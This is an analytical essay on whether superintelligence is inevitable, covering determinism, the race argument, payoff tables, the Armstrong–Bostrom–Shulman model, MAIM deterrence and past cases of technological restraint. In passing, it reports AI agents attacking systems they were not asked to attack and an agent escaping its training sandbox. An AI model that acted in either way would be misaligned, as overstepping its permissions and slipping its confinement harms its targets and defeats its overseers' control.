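Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. People can choose which corners to fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. A capability that nobody pursues may still arrive indirectly, or because general progress has made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, reading the first human genome took an international project thirteen years and almost $3 billion. A laboratory can now read one for less than $1,000, partly thanks to better computers, which engineers developed for other purposes.

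This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban only superintelligence. Other scientific research would continue under the ban, so Bostrom's condition would still hold, and superintelligence would become easier to build every year.

Bostrom lists two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continued. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail, because anyone who expects the ban to last will reject the conjecture for that reason.

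The conjecture also sets no date, and it leaves open whether or how people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order technologies arrive in and on the laws in force at the time. Someone could accept the conjecture and still want superintelligence to come a century later, after people have learned how to align it.

### Two telephones in one day

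Other arguments for inevitability rely on history. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the US patent office with nearly identical designs for a telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to make aluminium. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

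Later writers have drawn larger conclusions. Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, mostly the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order. Barnett and his co-founders compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and that people can dam for a while but not turn back. This is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and human choices barely alter its course.

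The 148 cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had died in 1875, people would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country, used the same science and hoped to sell to the same telegraph companies. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. When two people in one society have the same idea, we learn little about what would have happened if that society had wanted something else.

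A list of inventions that several people made also can't include anything that nobody made, so we can't use it alone to estimate how often an invention follows once the groundwork exists. We would also need to count the cases where the groundwork existed and nothing followed, and those leave few records.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought independent discovery was the normal pattern in science. According to his *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Governments and companies strongly influence which problems investigators work on, since they decide which research to pay for.

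People's decisions also affect the groundwork for superintelligence. Mechanize's founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it only two years later, which fits the pattern of inventions arriving soon after they become possible. But the computing power was available because people had spent years buying and improving the chips. Bell needed little more than a workshop and an assistant, whereas superintelligence requires data centres that cost billions of dollars each, and each one needs someone's approval.

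### Wheels without carts

Societies that developed separately are a better test than inventors who had read the same books. Barnett and colleagues note that when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, cities on a grid, professional armies and a bureaucracy that collected taxes, although the two civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

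In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but carried goods on their backs. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago finds that unconvincing, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows. He also mentions a geared device that the ancient Greeks used to predict the movements of the heavens, and that nobody matched for more than a thousand years.

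These cases show that useful inventions do not always appear promptly once they become possible, and the wheel shows that a society can invent something without putting it to serious use. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Mechanize's founders make later in their essay, that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages. The founders accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but on their view it proves little because its advantages would take decades to appear.

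Drago replies that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people decline a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages must have been too small. The objection is fair if the determinist judges the advantages afterwards. But people can also judge them beforehand, and most people who argue about superintelligence agree that it would offer enormous power to whoever controlled it, if anyone could. If states left it unbuilt for a century, the claim would have failed.

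Drago is less convincing when he mocks the essay's last line, which invites software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". He argues that if you really think something is inevitable, you needn't do anything to bring it about. This is the idle argument again, and Mechanize could answer as Chrysippus did, that hiring engineers is part of how full automation will inevitably come about. It also makes sense to hurry something that is coming anyway. But if automation comes only through the work of engineers, it would not come if nearly all of them stopped, so its inevitability depends on a prediction that they won't.

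### Missiles that kept getting more accurate

A technology can seem to follow a natural course because so many people expect it to. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the case of missile accuracy in his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. Around 1960, American long-range missiles typically missed their targets by more than a kilometre. By the late 1980s, the best missed by about a hundred metres. Many people involved saw this as ordinary technical progress that would continue by itself.

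MacKenzie found that improving missile accuracy took constant effort by particular institutions. Air force officers wanted missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and laboratories promised them further improvements in return for more money. Each side planned for accuracy to keep rising. Airlines bought navigation equipment based on similar instruments, but they cared more about reliability and cost, so designers worked on those instead.

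The history of computer chips is similar. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Chip makers came to treat "Moore's law" as a timetable. From the 1990s they published shared plans setting out what the next generations of chips would need, which helped suppliers have it ready.

Such a course can still be hard to change, because people will defend a trend once thousands of careers and billions of dollars depend on it. A determinist could also reply that institutions of this kind will always form around something as valuable as AI. But MacKenzie's study suggests looking for the causes of a trend in what people invest in it. A graph of steadily improving AI partly reflects how much money people have spent on it, so extending the line assumes that they will keep spending.

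### A few companies in one city

Borretti thinks that superintelligence is possible, and that machines will probably be able to do the brain's work faster and more cheaply. He denies that it is inevitable in the next decade or so, mainly because building it depends on so few companies and people. By his count, there are effectively two leading AI companies, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars on slight advances. So few researchers can do this work that they keep moving between the same employers.

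He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them, and even North Korea managed to build them, so in the 1950s or 1960s their spread would have looked much more inevitable than superintelligence does now. Only the United States and China are seriously competing to lead in AI. In principle, those two governments could decide to stop the leading AI efforts, though they might not trust each other to keep to such a decision.

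Borretti's argument is strong for the next few years but gets weaker with time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that costs 10 billion dollars today would cost about 2.4 million after eight years, even if chips became no cheaper, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Much of the improvement came from AI research, however, so a halt that covered research as well as large training runs would slow further improvement. Superintelligence could be far from 10-inevitable and still become very hard to prevent over fifty years.

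Borretti also responds to the claim that superintelligence is too profitable to forgo, like a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. He argues that humans would lose control of an economy run by such machines and would probably not benefit from it. But this shows only that building superintelligence would be unwise. An investor who thinks the danger is exaggerated will still fund it. The argument can prevent superintelligence only if enough decision-makers accept it.

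Borretti notes that the long trends cited to show that superintelligence is humanity's destiny could equally lead to humans who have greatly improved their own minds or copied them into computers. Trends that could lead to several incompatible futures cannot make any one of them inevitable.

### Who gains from the belief

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that technology companies make superintelligence seem inevitable because they profit from that impression. If superintelligence is near and unavoidable, investors have a reason to value companies without steady profits at hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments have a reason to leave those companies alone. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." He also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within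 a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. Such a date is soon enough to attract money but too far off for anyone to be held accountable if the prediction fails.

The companies' motive doesn't make them wrong. Many people who don't profit from AI also believe that superintelligence is inevitable, and some of them are terrified of it. The motive matters more when outsiders can't check the evidence. If an executive cites results the company won't publish as proof that superintelligence is two years away, it is reasonable to consider what the company gains if people believe the claim.

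O'Sullivan's stronger point is that believing superintelligence is inevitable helps bring it about. Investors put money into AI because superintelligence seems near. Researchers join the companies for the money and prestige, and other approaches to AI lose talent and funding. Governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. This argument fits badly with his suggestion that superintelligence is largely a story, since investment could not bring about something that was only a story.

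Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for this pattern in 1948. In his example, customers who believe a false rumour that their bank is insolvent withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make it insolvent.

The same could happen in a parliament. Suppose 60 of its 100 members favour a law against building superintelligence, but 15 of them won't support a law they think is bound to fail. If those 15 believe superintelligence is inevitable, the law gets 45 votes and is defeated, whereas otherwise it would get 60 and pass. If it is defeated, people will say the vote proves that nobody can stop AI, even though a majority wanted to.

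Only the belief that superintelligence is *inevitable* has this effect. The belief that it is near can have the opposite effect, because people who expect it soon and think they can prevent it have the strongest reason to try. Borretti complains that many AI safety organisations miss this difference when they announce that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years and that their job is to make sure it goes well.

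### Whether it is possible at all

Superintelligence can be inevitable only if it is possible, and some sceptics doubt that the idea makes sense. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, compares intelligence to beauty in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He thinks intelligence is a matter of judgement and covers many different skills, so he considers it a mistake to say that machines will have more of it than people.

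This is a good objection to putting every mind on a single scale, but superintelligence doesn't require one. An AI could outdo the best humans at proving theorems, planning budgets and negotiating treaties, with each task judged separately, just as a decathlete can beat a rival in all ten events without anyone having to define "athleticism".

Kaplan also argues that AI can't go on improving itself forever. A programmer might cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but a page can never load before the user asks for it. There is surely a limit, but the example doesn't show where it is. In chess, the limit is perfect play, and programs passed the best humans long before reaching it.

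Other doubts concerned companies' methods. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that adding data and computing power might not keep producing progress, and that investors might tire of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He noted that AI systems still made up basic facts, that human scientists deserved the credit for most discoveries attributed to AI, and that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

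Three years later, according to Borretti, the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions. Kaplan, who doesn't believe in superintelligence, writes about asking his self-driving Tesla to take him to the grocery store. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who expected current methods to stall well short of the best human mathematics was wrong.

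The results of 2026 don't settle whether the same methods will produce an AI that is better than people at nearly everything. The TASTE results showed that models have improved much less at judging research proposals. If that kind of judgement requires something current training can't provide, superintelligence could be decades away, even if AI proves many theorems in the meantime.

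## The argument that someone else will build it

People who think superintelligence would probably be a disaster may still decide to build it, because they expect somebody worse to build it otherwise. This *race argument* holds that refraining is pointless or harmful because a rival will go ahead. It depends on what particular competitors will do, not on any law of technological progress.

The argument has three premises: rivals will build superintelligence whatever we do, the first to build it will gain a lasting advantage, and we would use that advantage better than they would. "We" can mean a country or a company, and some of the premises are much more plausible for one than for the other.

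### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for building superintelligence before China does in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, much as newer technology helped American-led forces overwhelm Iraq's large army in 1991. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it.

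Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that if all companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He considered China the country most likely to overtake the United States. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

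Altman has applied similar reasoning to companies. In October 2026 he told his staff that he saw three possible outcomes for AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. An international agency could inspect AI developers, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Huxiu, which relies on The Information's two unnamed sources, reports that Altman preferred the agency and thought the third outcome very bad. But he also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. The competitors he had in mind included Anthropic, an American company subject to the same laws as OpenAI.

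### A game for two builders

A game with invented numbers shows when the race argument works. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, each gets 50 points. If only one builds it and things go well, that country gets 100 and the other, now facing a dominant rival, gets 20. If both build it and things go well, each gets 60. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so each country multiplies these scores by the chance of avoiding one.

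| Risk if one builds | Risk if both build | You build alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 48 | 18 | 50 |
| 60% | 70% | 40 | 18 | 8 | 50 |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

With risks of 10 and 20 per cent, building is better for each country whatever the other does. It gives 90 instead of 50 if the other refrains, and 48 instead of 18 if the other builds. Each country is therefore right to accept the race argument and build, but both then end up with 48, though they would have had 50 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

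With risks of 60 and 70 per cent, each country does better to refrain if the other refrains (50 against 40) and to build if the other builds (18 against 8). The choice then depends on trust, because a country does better to refrain if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to refrain.

If the risk of catastrophe rises from 60 to 90 per cent when a second country joins, refraining is better whatever the rival does. Even a country whose rival is building gets 8 by staying out and 6 by joining, because its own project would make a catastrophe so much more likely.

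The race argument therefore depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is and on what they think their rivals believe. One optimistic country is enough to start a race. If it puts the risks at 10 and 20 per cent, it will build regardless. A second country that puts them at 60 and 70 per cent would have preferred that nobody build, but it will now build as well.

Amodei's position changed during 2026 much as one would expect from the game. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts Amodei's January view that slowing down was impossible with the essay he published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote there that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked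 them to attack. Both reasons concern the danger of the technology rather than China's intentions.

Amodei has not given up the race argument. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. On 7 December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. Someone who would stop only if the rival stopped sees the game roughly as the table's middle row describes it. But the November essay also mentions AI's great benefits and Amodei's belief that people can build it safely, and a Chinese promise to stop would not affect either.

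### Cutting corners to stay ahead

The countries in the game choose only whether to build, but real developers also choose how careful to be, and care takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in "Racing to the precipice" (2013). Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first, and the winner's *s* is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a catastrophe.

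Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the second team can overtake it by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, and would then have about that chance of a safe victory. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

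The leader's level of care can therefore be as high as *d*/*e*, with a maximum of 1. If enmity is total, a lead of 0.2 allows care of only 0.2, and the race ends in catastrophe four times out of five. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows care of 0.5.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that knowing more about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with total enmity each have a skill that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both do best by choosing a care level of 0.5, which makes the risk of catastrophe 50 per cent. The average lead is one third, so if both teams know both skills, the average risk rises to 67 per cent. With enmity of 0.5, the same knowledge raises the risk from zero to about 42 per cent. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the strongest reason to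 take less care. Adding teams also raises the risk, which reaches 80 per cent with five teams that have total enmity and know nothing about anyone's skill.

This finding bears on OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits. According to Constantin, the company suggested comparing AI models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores. In the model of the race, publishing such scores would make the race worse. But the teams in it can't make agreements, and agreements are the main reason real companies might want to know one another's progress. A company is unlikely to respect a shared limit unless it trusts that the others are doing so.

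### Whether rivals would build it anyway

The race to build the atomic bomb began with a similar fear. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who later petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, helped persuade President Roosevelt that Germany might build one first. But the German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942. American investigators learned in late 1944 how far behind the Germans were, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone else did. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, but the work continued long after the reason for it had gone.

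China is a more serious competitor in AI than Germany turned out to be in nuclear weapons. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba said in 2025 that it aimed to build superintelligence. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably wider.

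Even with a three-month gap, China might take longer than three months to reach superintelligence if the United States stopped trying, because Chinese developers learn from American research and models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would have to pay for more of the research themselves.

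That research is extremely expensive. In a securities filing that November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Few companies could raise that much, though the Chinese state could.

Money alone would not buy enough chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and export rules have kept ASML from selling the most advanced ones to China. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful older chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Smuggling weakens the restrictions further. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators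 on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

So what China can build depends partly on what other countries sell it, which counts against the premise that rivals will build superintelligence "whatever we do". Trump's decision on the H200 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that coming second would be fatal. A government that fully believed this would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips, unless it thought the sales would keep China from developing its own.

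China's official policy focuses more on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. But China also treats AI as a strategic asset, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, but it has since agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

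Neither statement commits anyone to stop building. The talks show only that both governments are willing to discuss limits, and China might well refuse a halt or cheat on one. But the race argument depends on China going ahead even if the United States offered to stop, and nobody has yet tested whether it would. It would also be difficult for either side to check that the other had stopped.

The premise is even weaker when American companies apply it to one another. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that on the day Amodei called for slower progress, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Huang had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Agreeing committed the executives to little because, as Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry acting together. Still, their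 agreement suggests that several rivals would rather slow down together than race. A single government has the power to make all of them slow down.

### What a lead is worth

Supporters of the race argument often say that a lead makes safety possible. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. If the two were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. "Racing to the precipice" supports him, since a leader in its model can take more care as its lead grows.

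But a company can't use its country's lead to slow down if a domestic competitor is nearly as far ahead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of every Chinese developer and two weeks ahead of OpenAI. If it stops for six months to make its models safer, OpenAI will overtake it long before any Chinese developer catches up. To use the American lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together.

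At least one company has stayed competitive after a short pause. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the restricted environment in which the company was training it. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost", but by December its models were still among the best in the world. Staying competitive through a year-long pause would be much harder.

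Amodei also told ChinaTalk that the two ways to stay ahead are to go faster or to hold the other side back. He favours export controls on chips because they can preserve a lead without anyone having to hurry. This concedes an important point to critics of the race argument, because if controls can keep China two years behind, American companies have less reason to race and more time to spend on safety.

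How long an advantage would last is uncertain. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but that didn't prevent Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A superintelligence might be different, because its owner could use it to make further improvements to it. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years used to. The leader would still have only three months to use its advantage before its rival reached the same point, unless it stopped the rival first.

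Bauschard thinks advocates assert this part of the argument more than they demonstrate it. *The Race to What?* (2026), his reply to Amodei, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter in a war, and China is the world's largest manufacturer. An advocate of the race argument can answer that superintelligence would design better factories and weapons, but the factories would still take time to build, perhaps longer than the lead lasted.

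### Who would use it better

The premise that "we" would use superintelligence better has some merit when the rivals are countries. China's government censors its critics and watches its citizens closely, and they can't vote it out, whereas Americans can still replace their government. Anyone who expects one of the two countries to dominate the world has good reason to prefer the one whose voters can remove their government, although superintelligence might also help an American president or company escape democratic control.

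The argument is much harder to defend between companies, and believing it has created new competitors. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop advanced AI alone. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because of concerns about safety, and Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Each group thought it would be a better developer than the existing ones.

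Amodei replies that a careful company can improve the others. In the second part of his essay, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this effect a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Most of his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, so it is hard to judge whether the better practices have made up for the extra speed.

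Being the better ruler also matters only if somebody remains in control of the AI. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100 to Americans if their side builds it first and 20 if China does, while an unsafe one is worth nothing. Suppose also that racing raises the American chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. The average value of a safe outcome then rises from 60 to 84. If the chance of a safe outcome was 80 per cent without the race, racing is worthwhile only if that chance stays above about 57 per cent. Bauschard raises the same difficulty when he asks why the United States should expect to keep controlling an AI powerful enough to make every other advantage irrelevant.

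China has to make the same calculation about the United States. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticises Amodei for ignoring what scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*. One country takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as preparations for an attack and responds, and both end up less safe. When Americans say that they must have superintelligence first because its owner will dominate everyone else, they give Chinese officials a strong reason to build it. The premise that rivals will build superintelligence anyway can therefore be self-fulfilling.

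### Threatening to wreck each other's machines

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, its rivals might act before it succeeded. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their plan on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They oppose a secret American crash programme modelled on the atomic bomb project, arguing that rivals would notice it and might respond with force.

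Their alternative is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. If one country seemed close to superintelligence, another could sabotage the project through spies or cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has much less to gain by racing. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and building more of these chips at home.

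Deterrence changes the game above. With risks of 10 and 20 per cent, a country could expect a payoff of 90 by building alone and 50 if neither country built. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the builder with 40, because it had lost its investment. Building alone would then be worse than refraining only if sabotage was more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage worked half the time, the country could still expect 65 from building and would go ahead.

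In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that governments could rely on such a threat. Each government would have to believe that a rival took superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or start a total war. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. A nuclear test is also much easier to recognise than the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous. A government might not notice that moment, or might tell itself that it hadn't come.

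Sabotage might also gain very little time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to delay a project by months at least. Mowshowitz isn't confident of even that, since developers keep copies of their work and will get better at defending it as AI takes over more of the checking. Developers could also hide their data centres or put them in cities, where an attack would kill civilians. So under the plan, governments would agree in advance which projects they would treat as threatening, build data centres far from where people live, and allow inspections. Rivals that could agree on all this would already have overcome much of the distrust that the race argument depends on.

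## Technologies that were stopped, slowed or left unbuilt

The founders of Mechanize think people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Governments, companies and scientists have turned down some tempting technologies, which gives us one way to test this claim. How much we can learn about superintelligence from these cases depends on why people refused and whether anyone cheated.

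### Collecting the cases

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the assumption that slowing a technology would be "a radical and unheard-of move". She notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. This shows that a valuable invention can go unused for years, though in this case nobody had decided against it.

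AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, collects cases in which people did decide against a technology. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of three. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the covid-19 pandemic. Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, could be worth that much each year by the middle of the century. Some countries also gave up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

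The public would have received most of the two largest sums. A company that tested its vaccine sooner would have earned only a small part of the trillions, and nobody who cools the climate can charge everyone who benefits. Superintelligence would be more tempting to build, because its owner could expect to keep much of the gain.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since companies can sell electricity. Reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and China is building more than twenty, so *On Inevitability* exaggerates when it calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but it could still buy electricity or generate it in other ways. A country that gave up superintelligence while a rival went ahead might lose far more.

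The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a longer list, with about 160 candidates. His *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes some of them, including a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks states sometimes held back out of real concern about risks, treaties or their reputation, but that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility explain other cases. Some entries may not be examples of restraint. Maas says Americans turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly.

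We can't work out from any of these lists how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes looking for cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choosing a promising one to study. Suppose people faced 1,000 tempting technologies over the past century and turned down 20. A search for restraint might find all 20. If people had instead turned down 500, but only 20 of those decisions had left good records, the search would produce a list of the same length, even though the success rate would be 50 per cent rather than 2 per cent.

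Maas thinks that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that armies built and forget the plans that nobody carried out. That is plausible, but a researcher who looks for cases of restraint will tend to overestimate it. A fair estimate would require listing all the technologies that experts found tempting in, say, 1960 and checking what happened to each. The cases are still useful, because one clear example refutes the claim that people never hold back, and the details show what made restraint possible.

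### Cloned and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. A few fertility doctors soon promised to clone humans for infertile couples. Thirty years later, there is no evidence that anyone has succeeded, as Lin (2026) reports in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*.

No binding worldwide treaty forbids human reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how the United Nations began work on a treaty in 2001, but states disagreed about what it should ban. Some feared that a ban on cloned babies alone would imply approval of cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to do that research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted an ambiguous, non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Two years later, the United Nations University published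 a report whose title asked whether human reproductive cloning was inevitable. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, then debated a treaty for several years without agreeing on one.

National laws and doctors' own caution prevented human reproductive cloning instead. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk that many failures with human mothers. Demand was also small, because most infertile couples had other ways to have a child. Societies chose this restraint, but the high failure rate and low demand made the choice fairly easy.

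Gene editing is more tempting because it might spare a family a fatal inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, and he later went to prison for three years. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) recounts that he altered three embryos to try to make them immune to HIV and used them to start pregnancies.

*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 already banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, by weaker guidelines. The rules didn't stop He Jiankui, and neither did the people who knew of his plans. *How to stop rogue gene-editing of human embryos?* (Belluck, 2019) reports that He told Matthew Porteus, a Stanford geneticist, about his plans, and that Porteus spent about 40 minutes telling him not to go ahead. Other American researchers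 also knew.

However, nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since. Grace points out that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about such technologies without a formal agreement.

That caution is now under pressure. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project to edit embryos (NPR, 2025), and she has since started another, Origin Genomics. A Guardian profile of her by Kleeman (2026) has the headline quotation "There is no way to stop this". Making gene-edited babies was still illegal in the United States when Stein (2026) reported on it, but the company hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Other scientists have edited single-celled human embryos, and Tangermann (2026) reports fears that this could "open the floodgates".

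Many scientists had objected to germline editing mainly because it was not yet safe. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that even the organisers of the 2018 summit where He Jiankui spoke wanted a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. That objection weakens as the method improves. A halt on superintelligence "until it is safe" would have the same weakness, which is a serious problem if companies can make an AI look safe without making it safe.

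### Germs and bombs

In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. The United States gave up little, because germs act slowly and can spread to the side that released them, and it already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signing in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly enlarged its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

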